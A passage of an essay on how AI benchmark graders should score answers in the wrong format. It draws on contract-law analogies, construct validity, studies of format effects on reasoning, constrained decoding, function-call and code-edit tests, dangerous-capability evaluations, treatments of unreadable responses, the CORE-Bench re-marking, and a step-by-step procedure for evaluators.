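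For this reason, the dissenters are a better guide than the majority to what evidence a marker may use. Lord Jauncey would correct a date only if the notice itself showed that it was wrong, as when someone gives notice in 1974 to leave in 1973. A marker can go slightly further and use the question and the options, which the model also had, but not the reference answer.

A tenant and a landlord agree to the terms of a lease, and § 154 starts from the risks that the parties accepted. A model makes no such agreement with an evaluator. The evaluator can warn that answers in the wrong format will score zero, but the model has not accepted that risk in exchange for anything. So the case for enforcing the format rule has to come from what the evaluator wants to measure.

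Fairness in contract law also depends on the size of the loss. The Californian dealer could cancel partly because the misprint would have cost it thousands of dollars. If the error had been only $50, a court might have enforced the contract. An evaluator can't adjust the rule in this way, because the same rule has to apply to every model, however many points each one loses.

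## When the format is part of what is being tested

In *Mannai*, Lord Hoffmann forgave a wrong date but would not have forgiven paper of the wrong colour, because the colour would have been a requirement in its own right. An evaluator who asks for a set format has to decide whether it is that kind of requirement. In its most general form, the argument for reading for intent is that it usually isn't:

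1. A score should measure the ability it names.
2. Writing an answer in a set form is a different ability.
3. A correct answer in the wrong form still shows the ability that the score names.
4. So the grader should count it.

The opening claim is close to what psychologists call *construct validity*. A construct is something, such as mathematical reasoning, that we can't measure directly the way we measure height. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct its designers had in mind, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025).

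A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures, though. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that 65.1% of the questions in its English collection fall outside the subjects their benchmarks advertise. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who specialised in educational testing, offered a better starting point, which is to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score (*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, 2026). People take a high maths score to mean that the model can solve maths problems, and a high score for operating software to mean that the software will run. Output in the wrong format undermines the second conclusion much more than the first.

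The claim that form is a separate ability therefore holds only for some tests. The claim about correct answers holds only when the response has an intended answer that the reader didn't supply. Even when both claims hold, an evaluator may have good reason to want one score for both abilities, so it doesn't follow that they should be scored separately.

### Marks lost for the wrong reason

Messick uses the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than the ability under test. Suppose a student takes a 50-question exam with four options per question and marks the answers on a separate sheet. The student skips question 12 but forgets to leave row 12 blank, so every later answer is one row too high. Without the slip, a student who knows 90% of the answers would get about 44 marks. With it, the first 11 answers still earn about 10, but the other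 38 match the key only by chance and earn another 9 or 10. The total of about 19 is a very poor measure of what the student knows.

Strict marking can rank a model that is worse at maths above a better one. A model that solves 80% of the problems but puts only 60% of its correct answers in the required form scores 48%. Another that solves 60% and puts 95% of its correct answers in the required form scores 57%.

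Irrelevant features can also make a test too easy. For example, if a response endorses all four options and a model-based reader picks out the right one, the model gets a mark for a choice it didn't make.

### The case for strict marking

The best reply to the argument is that the two abilities do differ, but users need both. A model that ignores an instruction about form has done only part of what the user asked. The Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers defended their strict maths grader on these grounds.

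In September 2024, SandInTheDunes argued in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that real users care about getting a good answer, even in the wrong format. A maintainer replied that users want a model to copy the layout of their examples, for instance when it writes data in a particular format. The rule also exposed models that had become so tied to one format that they might be useless for some tasks.

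The following month, in reply to ChuckMcSneed, the maintainers said they were deliberately testing both mathematics and *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. They had seen models lose this ability after too much training in following instructions. They admitted the approach had limits and said they might loosen the format to focus on "true mathematical capabilities". Four months later they replaced the grader with Math-Verify.

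The skill they described is real and useful, but the score was a bad way to report it. Someone who saw a low number under a maths heading couldn't tell whether the model was bad at maths or had put its answers in a box. The rule didn't measure in-context learning well either, since a model that couldn't solve the problems scored zero even if it copied the format of the examples exactly. A direct test would use questions that every model can answer, show examples in an unusual layout, and count how often the model copies that layout.

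### Unreadable answers in Korean

Counting unreadable answers as wrong is easier to defend when the test measures skill in a language, since following an instruction partly depends on understanding it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* ran 15 open models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean questions from existing benchmarks. For questions with a fixed or short answer, the prompts in both languages asked for the answer in a LaTeX box. Gemma-3 4B's answers were unreadable on 97.99% of the Korean questions and 13.33% of the English ones. The paper scored such answers as wrong, on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language.

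The gap between the languages partly supports them, since a model that follows an instruction in English but not in Korean probably understands Korean less well. But the 97.99% is exactly the share of Korean responses that had no box, and more than half of Gemma's Korean responses stated an answer in a wording that a simple rule could recognise. The model lost nearly all its marks by repeatedly missing one instruction, and a model can miss that instruction even when it knows the answer to a question about Korean law.

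To test how much this mattered, the researchers wrote better extraction rules for Korean and rescored all the responses. The old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 in every question category they examined. They concluded that failed extraction was unlikely to explain why the models ranked differently in Korean and English.

That conclusion is reasonable for the ranking as a whole, but the correlation is not very informative about any single model. Among 15 models, one can rise two places and push two others down by one, and the correlation is still 0.989. The researchers traced most of the small remaining differences to Gemma-3 4B. The appendix gives conflicting figures for how much stayed unreadable for that model, with 1.14% in one table and 43.4% in another. The re-marking doesn't test the original justification either, because it can't show whether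 a missing box comes from weak Korean or from a formatting habit.

### Does asking for a format make models reason worse?

Scoring what a model meant can credit a correct answer given in the wrong format, but it can't recover an answer the model never reached because the format interfered with its reasoning. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how often this happens. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats such as JSON tended to hurt reasoning but could help with classification, perhaps because they limit the answers a model can choose.

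Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free-form responses with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on questions in maths, science and logic. To keep extraction failures out of the comparison, they used a looser pattern to search for the answer in any response that didn't parse. On maths questions, the patterns still missed correct answers inside the markup, so a language model graded those responses. This reduced the measured accuracy loss from formatting, which suggests that studies with cruder graders have counted some extraction failures as reasoning failures.

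The six open models still lost accuracy. Formatting significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of 144 combinations of model, task, format and method, and raised it in 4. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt merely asked for a format.

Some systems also enforce the format through *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that would break it. In the open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

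Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the accuracy a model loses to a required format depends on how close the model is to its limit. Fan gave models 100 hard competition problems with three kinds of prompt: a single line asking for step-by-step reasoning, a request for a detailed analysis in prose, and a request for the same analysis in a long JSON structure. The table shows the percentage correct.

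| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's score collapsed mostly because of a length limit. About half of its JSON responses hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku scored 84.0%, higher than it had with detailed prose under the lower limit. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its result is better evidence that formatting can harm reasoning itself.

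Sonnet may be more sensitive to format than the table suggests. In a later check, it scored 60% and 63% with the long JSON structure, though its scores with other prompts hadn't changed. Fan blames a change in the service that hosts the model. Even so, a change that affects only one format is a drawback of that format for anyone using the service.

The two studies used different structures, which may explain why their results for Haiku seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues used fairly simple ones. When Fan cut the JSON down to a light structure with one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly more than with free-form reasoning. A short, simple format does not appear to lower this model's score. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

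### When enforcement raises the score

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend enforcement with a proof. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer, and the correct answer fits the required format. Blocking the forbidden tokens shares their probability among the permitted ones, so

```
P(correct answer, enforced) = P(correct answer, not enforced) / Z
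```

Z is the product, over the steps of the correct answer, of the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens. It can't exceed 1, so enforcement can't lower the chance of the correct answer. If a one-token answer has a 60% chance of being correct and in the right form, and the model puts 20% on forbidden tokens, Z is 0.8 and enforcement raises the chance to 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

In the proof, a correct answer counts as wrong if the grader can't extract it. Suppose 15 of those 20 points were for correct answers written in another form, such as "seven ninths" for 7/9. Scoring for intent would then give 75% without any enforcement. So some of the benefit of enforcement comes from recovering points lost to strict marking.

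This probably explains part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, who recovered many badly formatted answers before measuring the effect of enforcement. The proof also takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover models that have to reason inside the JSON. Both groups agree that asking for the format in the prompt does more harm than enforcing it.

Nguyen and colleagues found gains of up to 17.4% from *validity constraints*, which also block answers that can't be right. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. This constraint makes sense in a product, because the programmer knows how many names there are. But in a test of whether a model can do the task unaided, it makes the task easier without making the model more capable.

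Evaluators can avoid most of the harm by letting the model reason first and asking for the format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. Fan's version, which put both stages in one prompt, recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

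### Knowledge exams

A history or medicine test is meant to show what the model knows, and where the model puts the answer letter is irrelevant to that, so the grader should go by what the model meant. If option A is Europe and the model writes "the answer is Europe", it has answered the question.

Scoring what a model meant is appropriate only if the test measures knowledge alone. If a model answers a Korean history question correctly in English, the answer should get the mark on a history exam but could reasonably be denied it on an exam in written Korean.

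### Function calls

In *function calling*, a program describes the functions it offers, such as one that looks up the weather, and the model replies with a function's name and the values to pass to that function. The program then runs the function. According to *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), the model has to produce a syntactically correct call and assign the right values to it.

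Suppose the model replies, "I would look up the weather in Paris." A reader can tell which function call it meant, but the program has nothing to run. The test is meant to predict whether the program will work, so the reply fails. Strict marking is right here because the format is part of what is being tested. Lee and colleagues similarly warn against applying their results to function calling, where the constraints express what makes an output correct.

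The grader should be as strict as the program that will receive the call. If that program ignores extra spaces or repairs a missing bracket, the grader should too, or it will reject calls that would have worked. The values in the call need a separate equivalence check, since a weather service may accept both "Paris" and "Paris, France". *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* cites the difficulty of deciding when a call is valid as one reason no standard benchmark existed before.

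Format can also be studied directly. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, which documents a tool for running the fourth version of the Berkeley benchmark, lists format sensitivity among the things tested, along with web search and memory. *ToolScan* (2024) tracks incorrect-format errors separately, so a developer can see whether a model chose the wrong function or chose the right one but formatted the call incorrectly.

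None of this justifies using function calls to collect answers on other tests. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answers to the competition problems through a function call, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model usually sent the call with no working, so the 10% reflects the effect of the interface much more than the model's mathematical ability.

### Code edits

A coding assistant often edits a file by quoting the lines to be replaced, followed by the new lines. A tool searches the file for the quoted text and replaces it with the new lines. If the file contains `return total / count` and the model quotes `return total/count`, an exact search finds nothing and the file is unchanged.

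Developers want a working file, so a test of coding assistants should apply each edit with the tool developers will use and then run the program's tests. An edit the tool can't apply should fail, even if the new code is good. But the tool can be lenient. If the text to be replaced matches only one place in the file when spaces within a line are ignored, the tool can safely apply the edit there, because there is only one plausible correction. If two places match, it should reject the edit. Many assistants also receive the error message and can try again, in which case the grader should judge only the final file.

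The verdict changes if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can find and fix a bug. A failed search is then weak evidence about that ability, and the evaluator could score the edit the model intended or let the model return the whole corrected file.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. A low score suggests that the model is safe, so rejecting a correct answer because of its format makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model writes a working attack command in an ordinary sentence, but the test software accepts commands only inside a marked block. The software records that the model did nothing, even though a criminal could copy the command and run it.

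Strict marking is the wrong choice here, and marking the stored responses for intent may not be enough, because the model never saw the result of the first misread command and couldn't continue. The evaluator has to fix the software or the prompt and run the test again.

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, recommends that evaluators use the best-performing version of the model and its tools, then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" and real ones. A spurious failure is easy to fix and doesn't reflect a real limit on the model, while a real one has no obvious fix. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), METR's founder describes removing spurious failures on a set of practice tasks before running the test tasks. Keeping the two sets apart stops evaluators from tailoring their fixes to the test.

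Evaluators still have to decide how much to correct a model's output before scoring it. Correcting a command's layout is reasonable, because anyone misusing the model could do it. Correcting a step the model got wrong is reasonable only if the people the evaluator is worried about could correct it too, and an expert could repair much more than a novice. A grader that gives too much credit overstates the danger, which may lead to needless restrictions on a harmless model. For this kind of test, overstating the danger is usually less harmful than understating it.

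METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that finding and correcting spurious failures during a test can also take a lot of labour, though it lowers the chance of missing an important capability. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it couldn't put a confident upper limit on what the model could do, partly because many of the failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended.

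## Choosing a marking rule and reporting its effect

When a grader can't extract an answer from a response, the evaluator still has to decide how that response affects the score. The evaluator can count it as wrong, leave it out of the total, pick an answer at random, pass it to a person or another model, or ask the model again.

### Counting it wrong or leaving it out

Counting unreadable responses as wrong means every model is scored on the same questions, and no model can raise its score by giving unreadable responses. But a model can lose marks on questions it got right.

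Leaving unreadable answers out of the score gives each model a different test, though it can look neutral because the grader doesn't know whether those answers were right. Suppose a model writes readable answers to only the 500 easiest of 1,000 questions and gets 475 of them right. It scores 95%, ahead of a model that answered all 1,000 and got 900 right, which scores 90%.

An extreme case of this is Gemma-4's score on a CTI-Bench task in which models name the type of software weakness behind a reported vulnerability. Only two of its 1,000 answers were readable, and it scored 100% on those. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, and neither score is a good measure of the model's ability. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a standardised prompt and a model-based reader, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

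AthenaBench also leaves out unreadable answers on a task where models rate the severity of vulnerabilities, and nine of the ten models gave such answers. Marks on this task depend on how far a rating is from the correct one, so an evaluator who keeps the unreadable answers has to choose a penalty. Berriche and colleagues gave each one the largest possible error, and the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4. This penalty is harsh because most wrong ratings are not that far off. Using the average error of a random rating would be gentler and still wouldn't reward unreadable answers.

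The grader can also fail, which isn't the model's fault. Berriche and colleagues' software counts unreadable answers as wrong but leaves out a question if its request to the model-based reader fails. This is fair if the failures are random. But if the reader fails more often on long responses, leaving those questions out may exclude more of the harder ones, so resending the request is better.

### Guessing at random

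MMLU-Pro's grader guesses when it finds no answer, and *ABCD* describes this as the standard fallback for multiple-choice tests. The usual argument for it is that a student who has to fill in every row of an answer sheet would guess too. If a question has k options, guessing raises the score on average by

```
unreadable rate / k
```

If 10% of a model's answers are unreadable, scoring them as random guesses instead of marking them wrong adds about one point on a ten-option test and 2.5 points on a four-option test. Under this rule, a model that never gives a readable answer scores about 25% on the four-option test, the same as a model that guesses on every question.

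Guessing also means that the same stored responses can get a different score each time someone marks them. Evaluators can avoid this noise and keep the same average effect by giving each unreadable response 1/k of a mark, where k is the number of options. *ABCD*'s fallback picks the option closest in meaning to the response's last sentence. This uses what the model wrote, but it produces an answer even when the response contains none.

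### Passing it to a second reader

MedVision is a benchmark in which models measure tumours, angles and distances in medical images and locate things in them. Its published scores accept an answer only between a pair of answer tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a second set of scores that uses a model-based reader, Gemma-4 31B, to find answers written elsewhere. The design limits the reader in four ways:

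1. The reader sees neither the image nor the correct value, and it only looks for the answer. It never judges whether the answer is right.
2. It has to quote the sentence in which it found the answer.
3. A program checks that the quotation appears in the response, then takes the digits from the quotation. A number that the model never wrote can't enter the results.
4. The reader can add answers that the strict rule missed, but it can't change an answer that the strict rule found.

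The table shows the share of responses without a readable answer, across 18 models.

| Task | Responses | Strict rule | With the reader | Worst model under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 23.0% | 10.3% | Llama-3.2-11B, 85% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | 9.9% | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 90.8% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 1.6% | GLM-4.6V, 40.0% |

MedVision reports the reader's effect as a rise in "success", from 14.5% to 97.9% for Llama-3.2-11B on tumours. Success here seems to mean that the program found an answer, whether or not the measurement was accurate, because the overall success rates under the strict rule are exactly 100% minus the rejection rates.

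The fourth limit protects the published numbers but also preserves any mistakes the strict rule made when it did extract something. MedVision partly makes up for this by running the reader on every response and reporting how often it agrees with the strict rule. Processing all of the roughly 496,000 responses took about 13 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The reader's output varies between runs even with random sampling turned off, so MedVision advises evaluators to keep the output files as the official record.

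### Asking the model again

When a model's first response stops before reaching an answer, a second request can get one, but a closer reading of the first response can't. Florida's polling-place scanners similarly returned overvoted ballots so that voters could correct them. Voters weren't taking a test, though, and a model that gets a second attempt at a question may score higher than its first response deserved.

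Suppose a model gave 100 unreadable responses and would get 70% of those questions right on a fresh attempt. Asking them all again adds about 70 marks, including some for questions the model first got wrong. Another model that gave its wrong answers in a readable form gets no second attempt.

Some precautions reduce this advantage. The evaluator can ask the model only to restate its first answer, as Jo and colleagues did, and should ask only when extraction fails. If the evaluator also asked after a failed equivalence check, the model could infer that its answer was wrong, which on a four-option question leaves only three choices. Every model should get the same number of retries. The model may still change its answer, so the evaluator should label answers from a second request and score them separately.

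The score with a retry is more useful to a developer whose program sends badly formed output back to the model, because the developer needs to know how often the model is right within, say, two attempts.

### Two models on 1,000 questions

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Model A gives 900 readable answers, of which 720 are right. A careful reader finds that 70 of its 100 unreadable responses give the right answer. Model B gives 995 readable answers, of which 760 are right, and the reader finds that 3 of its 5 unreadable responses are right.

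Let N be the number of questions, R the number of readable answers that are right, and U the number of unreadable responses. Every treatment except asking again amounts to a claim about x, the number of unreadable responses that deserve a mark:

```
score = (R + x) / N,   where 0 ≤ x ≤ U
```

Leaving out unreadable responses gives a score of R / (N − U). This assumes that the model was right as often on its unreadable responses as on its readable ones, which is the same as setting x to U × R / (N − U). For model A, that means 80 right out of 100, but the careful reader found 70.

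| Treatment | Right among A's 100 unreadable | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | B |
| Guess among four options | 25 on average | 74.5 | 76.1 | B |
| Read for intent | 70 | 79.0 | 76.3 | A |
| Leave out | 80 | 80.0 | 76.4 | A |
| Count as right | 100 | 82.0 | 76.5 | A |

Nobody would use the last row as a marking rule, but it gives the upper bound. With x at 0 and then at U, the score must lie between

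```
R / N   and   (R + U) / N
```

The bounds are 72.0 and 82.0 for model A, and 76.0 and 76.5 for model B. Each model's bounds differ by its unreadable rate, U / N, so readers can calculate both bounds from the strict score and that rate.

The bounds also imply that the model with the higher strict score stays ahead under any treatment of unreadable responses if its lead is larger than the other model's unreadable rate. Here model B leads by 4 points and model A's unreadable rate is 10%, so the order could change. If at least 46 of model A's unreadable responses are right, it comes out ahead however many of model B's five are right. If no more than 39 of model A's are right, it stays behind. Reading all 105 unreadable responses would settle the order.

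Whatever the reading shows, a developer whose program can use only answers in the required form should still prefer model B.

These bounds cover only unreadable responses. They don't cover mistakes in marking readable ones, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found to be the larger problem for their pattern grader, or chance in which questions were chosen for the test. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.9 points, so model A's 2.7-point lead under reading for intent could easily be due to chance. Models usually find the same questions hard, which makes the real standard error somewhat smaller.

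For Gemma-4 on the CTI-Bench task, the bounds are 0.2% and 100.0%. With bounds that wide, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the model and needs to fix the prompt or the grader and rerun the test.

### Re-marking CORE-Bench

Evaluators often discover faults in their marking only after publishing scores. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents, models that can run software, can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. In December 2025 its developers announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% before they corrected the marking and 95% after. Nicholas Carlini, who submitted the run, had pointed out several of the errors.

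One cause was a tolerance that could be zero. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where the result of a further run would probably fall. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval contained only that number, and the grader rejected answers that differed by a rounding error. Other tasks were loosely worded, and the grader rejected valid interpretations of them. The developers read Opus 4.5's responses to the eight affected tasks and marked all eight correct. They also removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

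The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the two scores as 77.78% and 95.5%, consistent with 35 of 45 tasks correct and 42 of 44. The gain is seven tasks, so the grader had presumably already accepted one of the eight. Removing the ninth task accounts for only about two percentage points of the increase, since 42 of 45 would be 93.3%.

The developers don't seem to have re-marked any other model. As of May 2026 the leaderboard listed 49 results, and only Opus 4.5's top result had a hand-marked score beside the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 28 out of 45, or 62.22%. If the faulty marking had wrongly failed it on all eight tasks, its corrected score would be 36 out of 44, or 81.8%, so Opus 4.5 would probably still lead. But the true gap could be from about 14 to 32 points.

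The developers have a good explanation for why the errors surfaced so late. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and flaws in a grader have little effect when agents seldom reach an answer. Opus 4.5, however, often solved a task by a correct method that the developers hadn't anticipated. Weaker models therefore probably lost fewer marks to the faulty rules. This is a guess, but someone could check it using the run records, which can be downloaded from the leaderboard.

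The developers had planned to test agents on a private set of different papers once an agent scored above 80%. Opus 4.5 fell just short of that threshold under the original marking but passed it easily under the corrected marking.

Correcting a plainly wrong grader is better than leaving it alone, but the corrections can bias scores if someone checks only some of the responses. The developers read the responses that a leading model had lost marks for, so any corrections to those marks could only raise its score. They also mention another benchmark, TauBench, whose grader had counted empty responses as successes, an error that re-reading failures would not reveal.

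A correction is fair if the evaluator could have written it without knowing which model would gain. For example, a program can apply the rule "Accept answers that differ only by rounding error" to every stored run. A list of eight responses that now count as correct covers only one model, so it invites the same suspicion as Palm Beach's rule changes.

Marking errors can distort measurements other than accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes agents that stated how confident they were in their work. An agent that is rightly confident it solved a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers kept only tasks without known grading errors, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

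### A procedure for evaluators

Official guidance on these choices is recent and voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft for public comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft asks evaluators to document what they are trying to measure and to report the uncertainty in their scores. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance that builds on that draft. The steps below combine this advice with the evidence about marking.

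1. **Write the rule before seeing any results.** It should state which forms of answer count, what happens to contradictory, repeated and unfinished answers, how unreadable responses enter the score, and which score will be the headline figure. Once the results are in, every one of these choices has a known winner. The network recommends *preregistration*, in which evaluators document and approve the plan before they start work with the model.

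2. **Try the rule out on separate questions.** Nobody can foresee every way a model will write an answer, so the first version of a rule usually needs repair. Repairing it on the questions that produce the final score risks fitting it to the habits of whichever model the evaluator happened to read. The network suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score, though it treats the percentages as a rule of thumb.

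3. **Apply the same rule to every model.** Otherwise part of the difference between two scores is a difference in marking. The network says that graders and scoring criteria should always be the same, but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find the best each model can do. A prompt that suits one model's habits can reduce its unreadable rate without any change to the marking.

4. **Hide the model's name and the reference answer from whoever reads for intent.** A reader who knows the model may give it credit for its reputation, and a reader who knows the right answer tends to find it. Mixing the models' responses together helps too, because a long run of responses in one style can give the model away. The readers should also see a random sample of responses that the strict rule did mark, both right and wrong, to catch wrong acceptances. If the reader is a model, the evaluator should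 check a sample of its decisions against a person's.

5. **Keep every raw response.** Without them, an evaluator who corrects a faulty rule has to run every model again. The record should include the exact prompt, the model version, the grading code and the reader's own output. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine such settings in each of eight benchmarks, and for 44 of the 72 they couldn't reproduce the setting from the documentation alone.

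6. **Publish both scores and the unreadable rate.** For model A, the entry would be 72.0% under strict marking, 79.0% when read for intent and 10.0% unreadable, with a note that unreadable responses count as wrong in the first figure. Readers can then use whichever score suits their purpose and work out the bounds. Results for each question help as well, because they let other people try a different rule. Princeton's comment quotes the NIST draft as advising evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results".

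7. **If the rule has to change, re-mark everyone and number the versions.** The old scores should stay visible beside the new ones, so that readers can tell a better model from a kinder grader. The network recommends version numbers like those for software, with a new main number for a significant change in design, and a record of what changed, why, and how it affected the results.

Following all of these steps costs money, and the network doesn't establish which ones an evaluator with a small budget should do first. Saving the responses and publishing the share the grader couldn't read are the cheapest steps, because the grader already has both, and they allow someone else to do the remaining steps later.

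In its official guidance, the network advises evaluators to read transcripts for formatting errors, but gives no rule for counting a response that the grader can't parse. Berriche and colleagues want every benchmark to publish its policy on these responses and the percentage affected, in the same release as the questions and the grading code.
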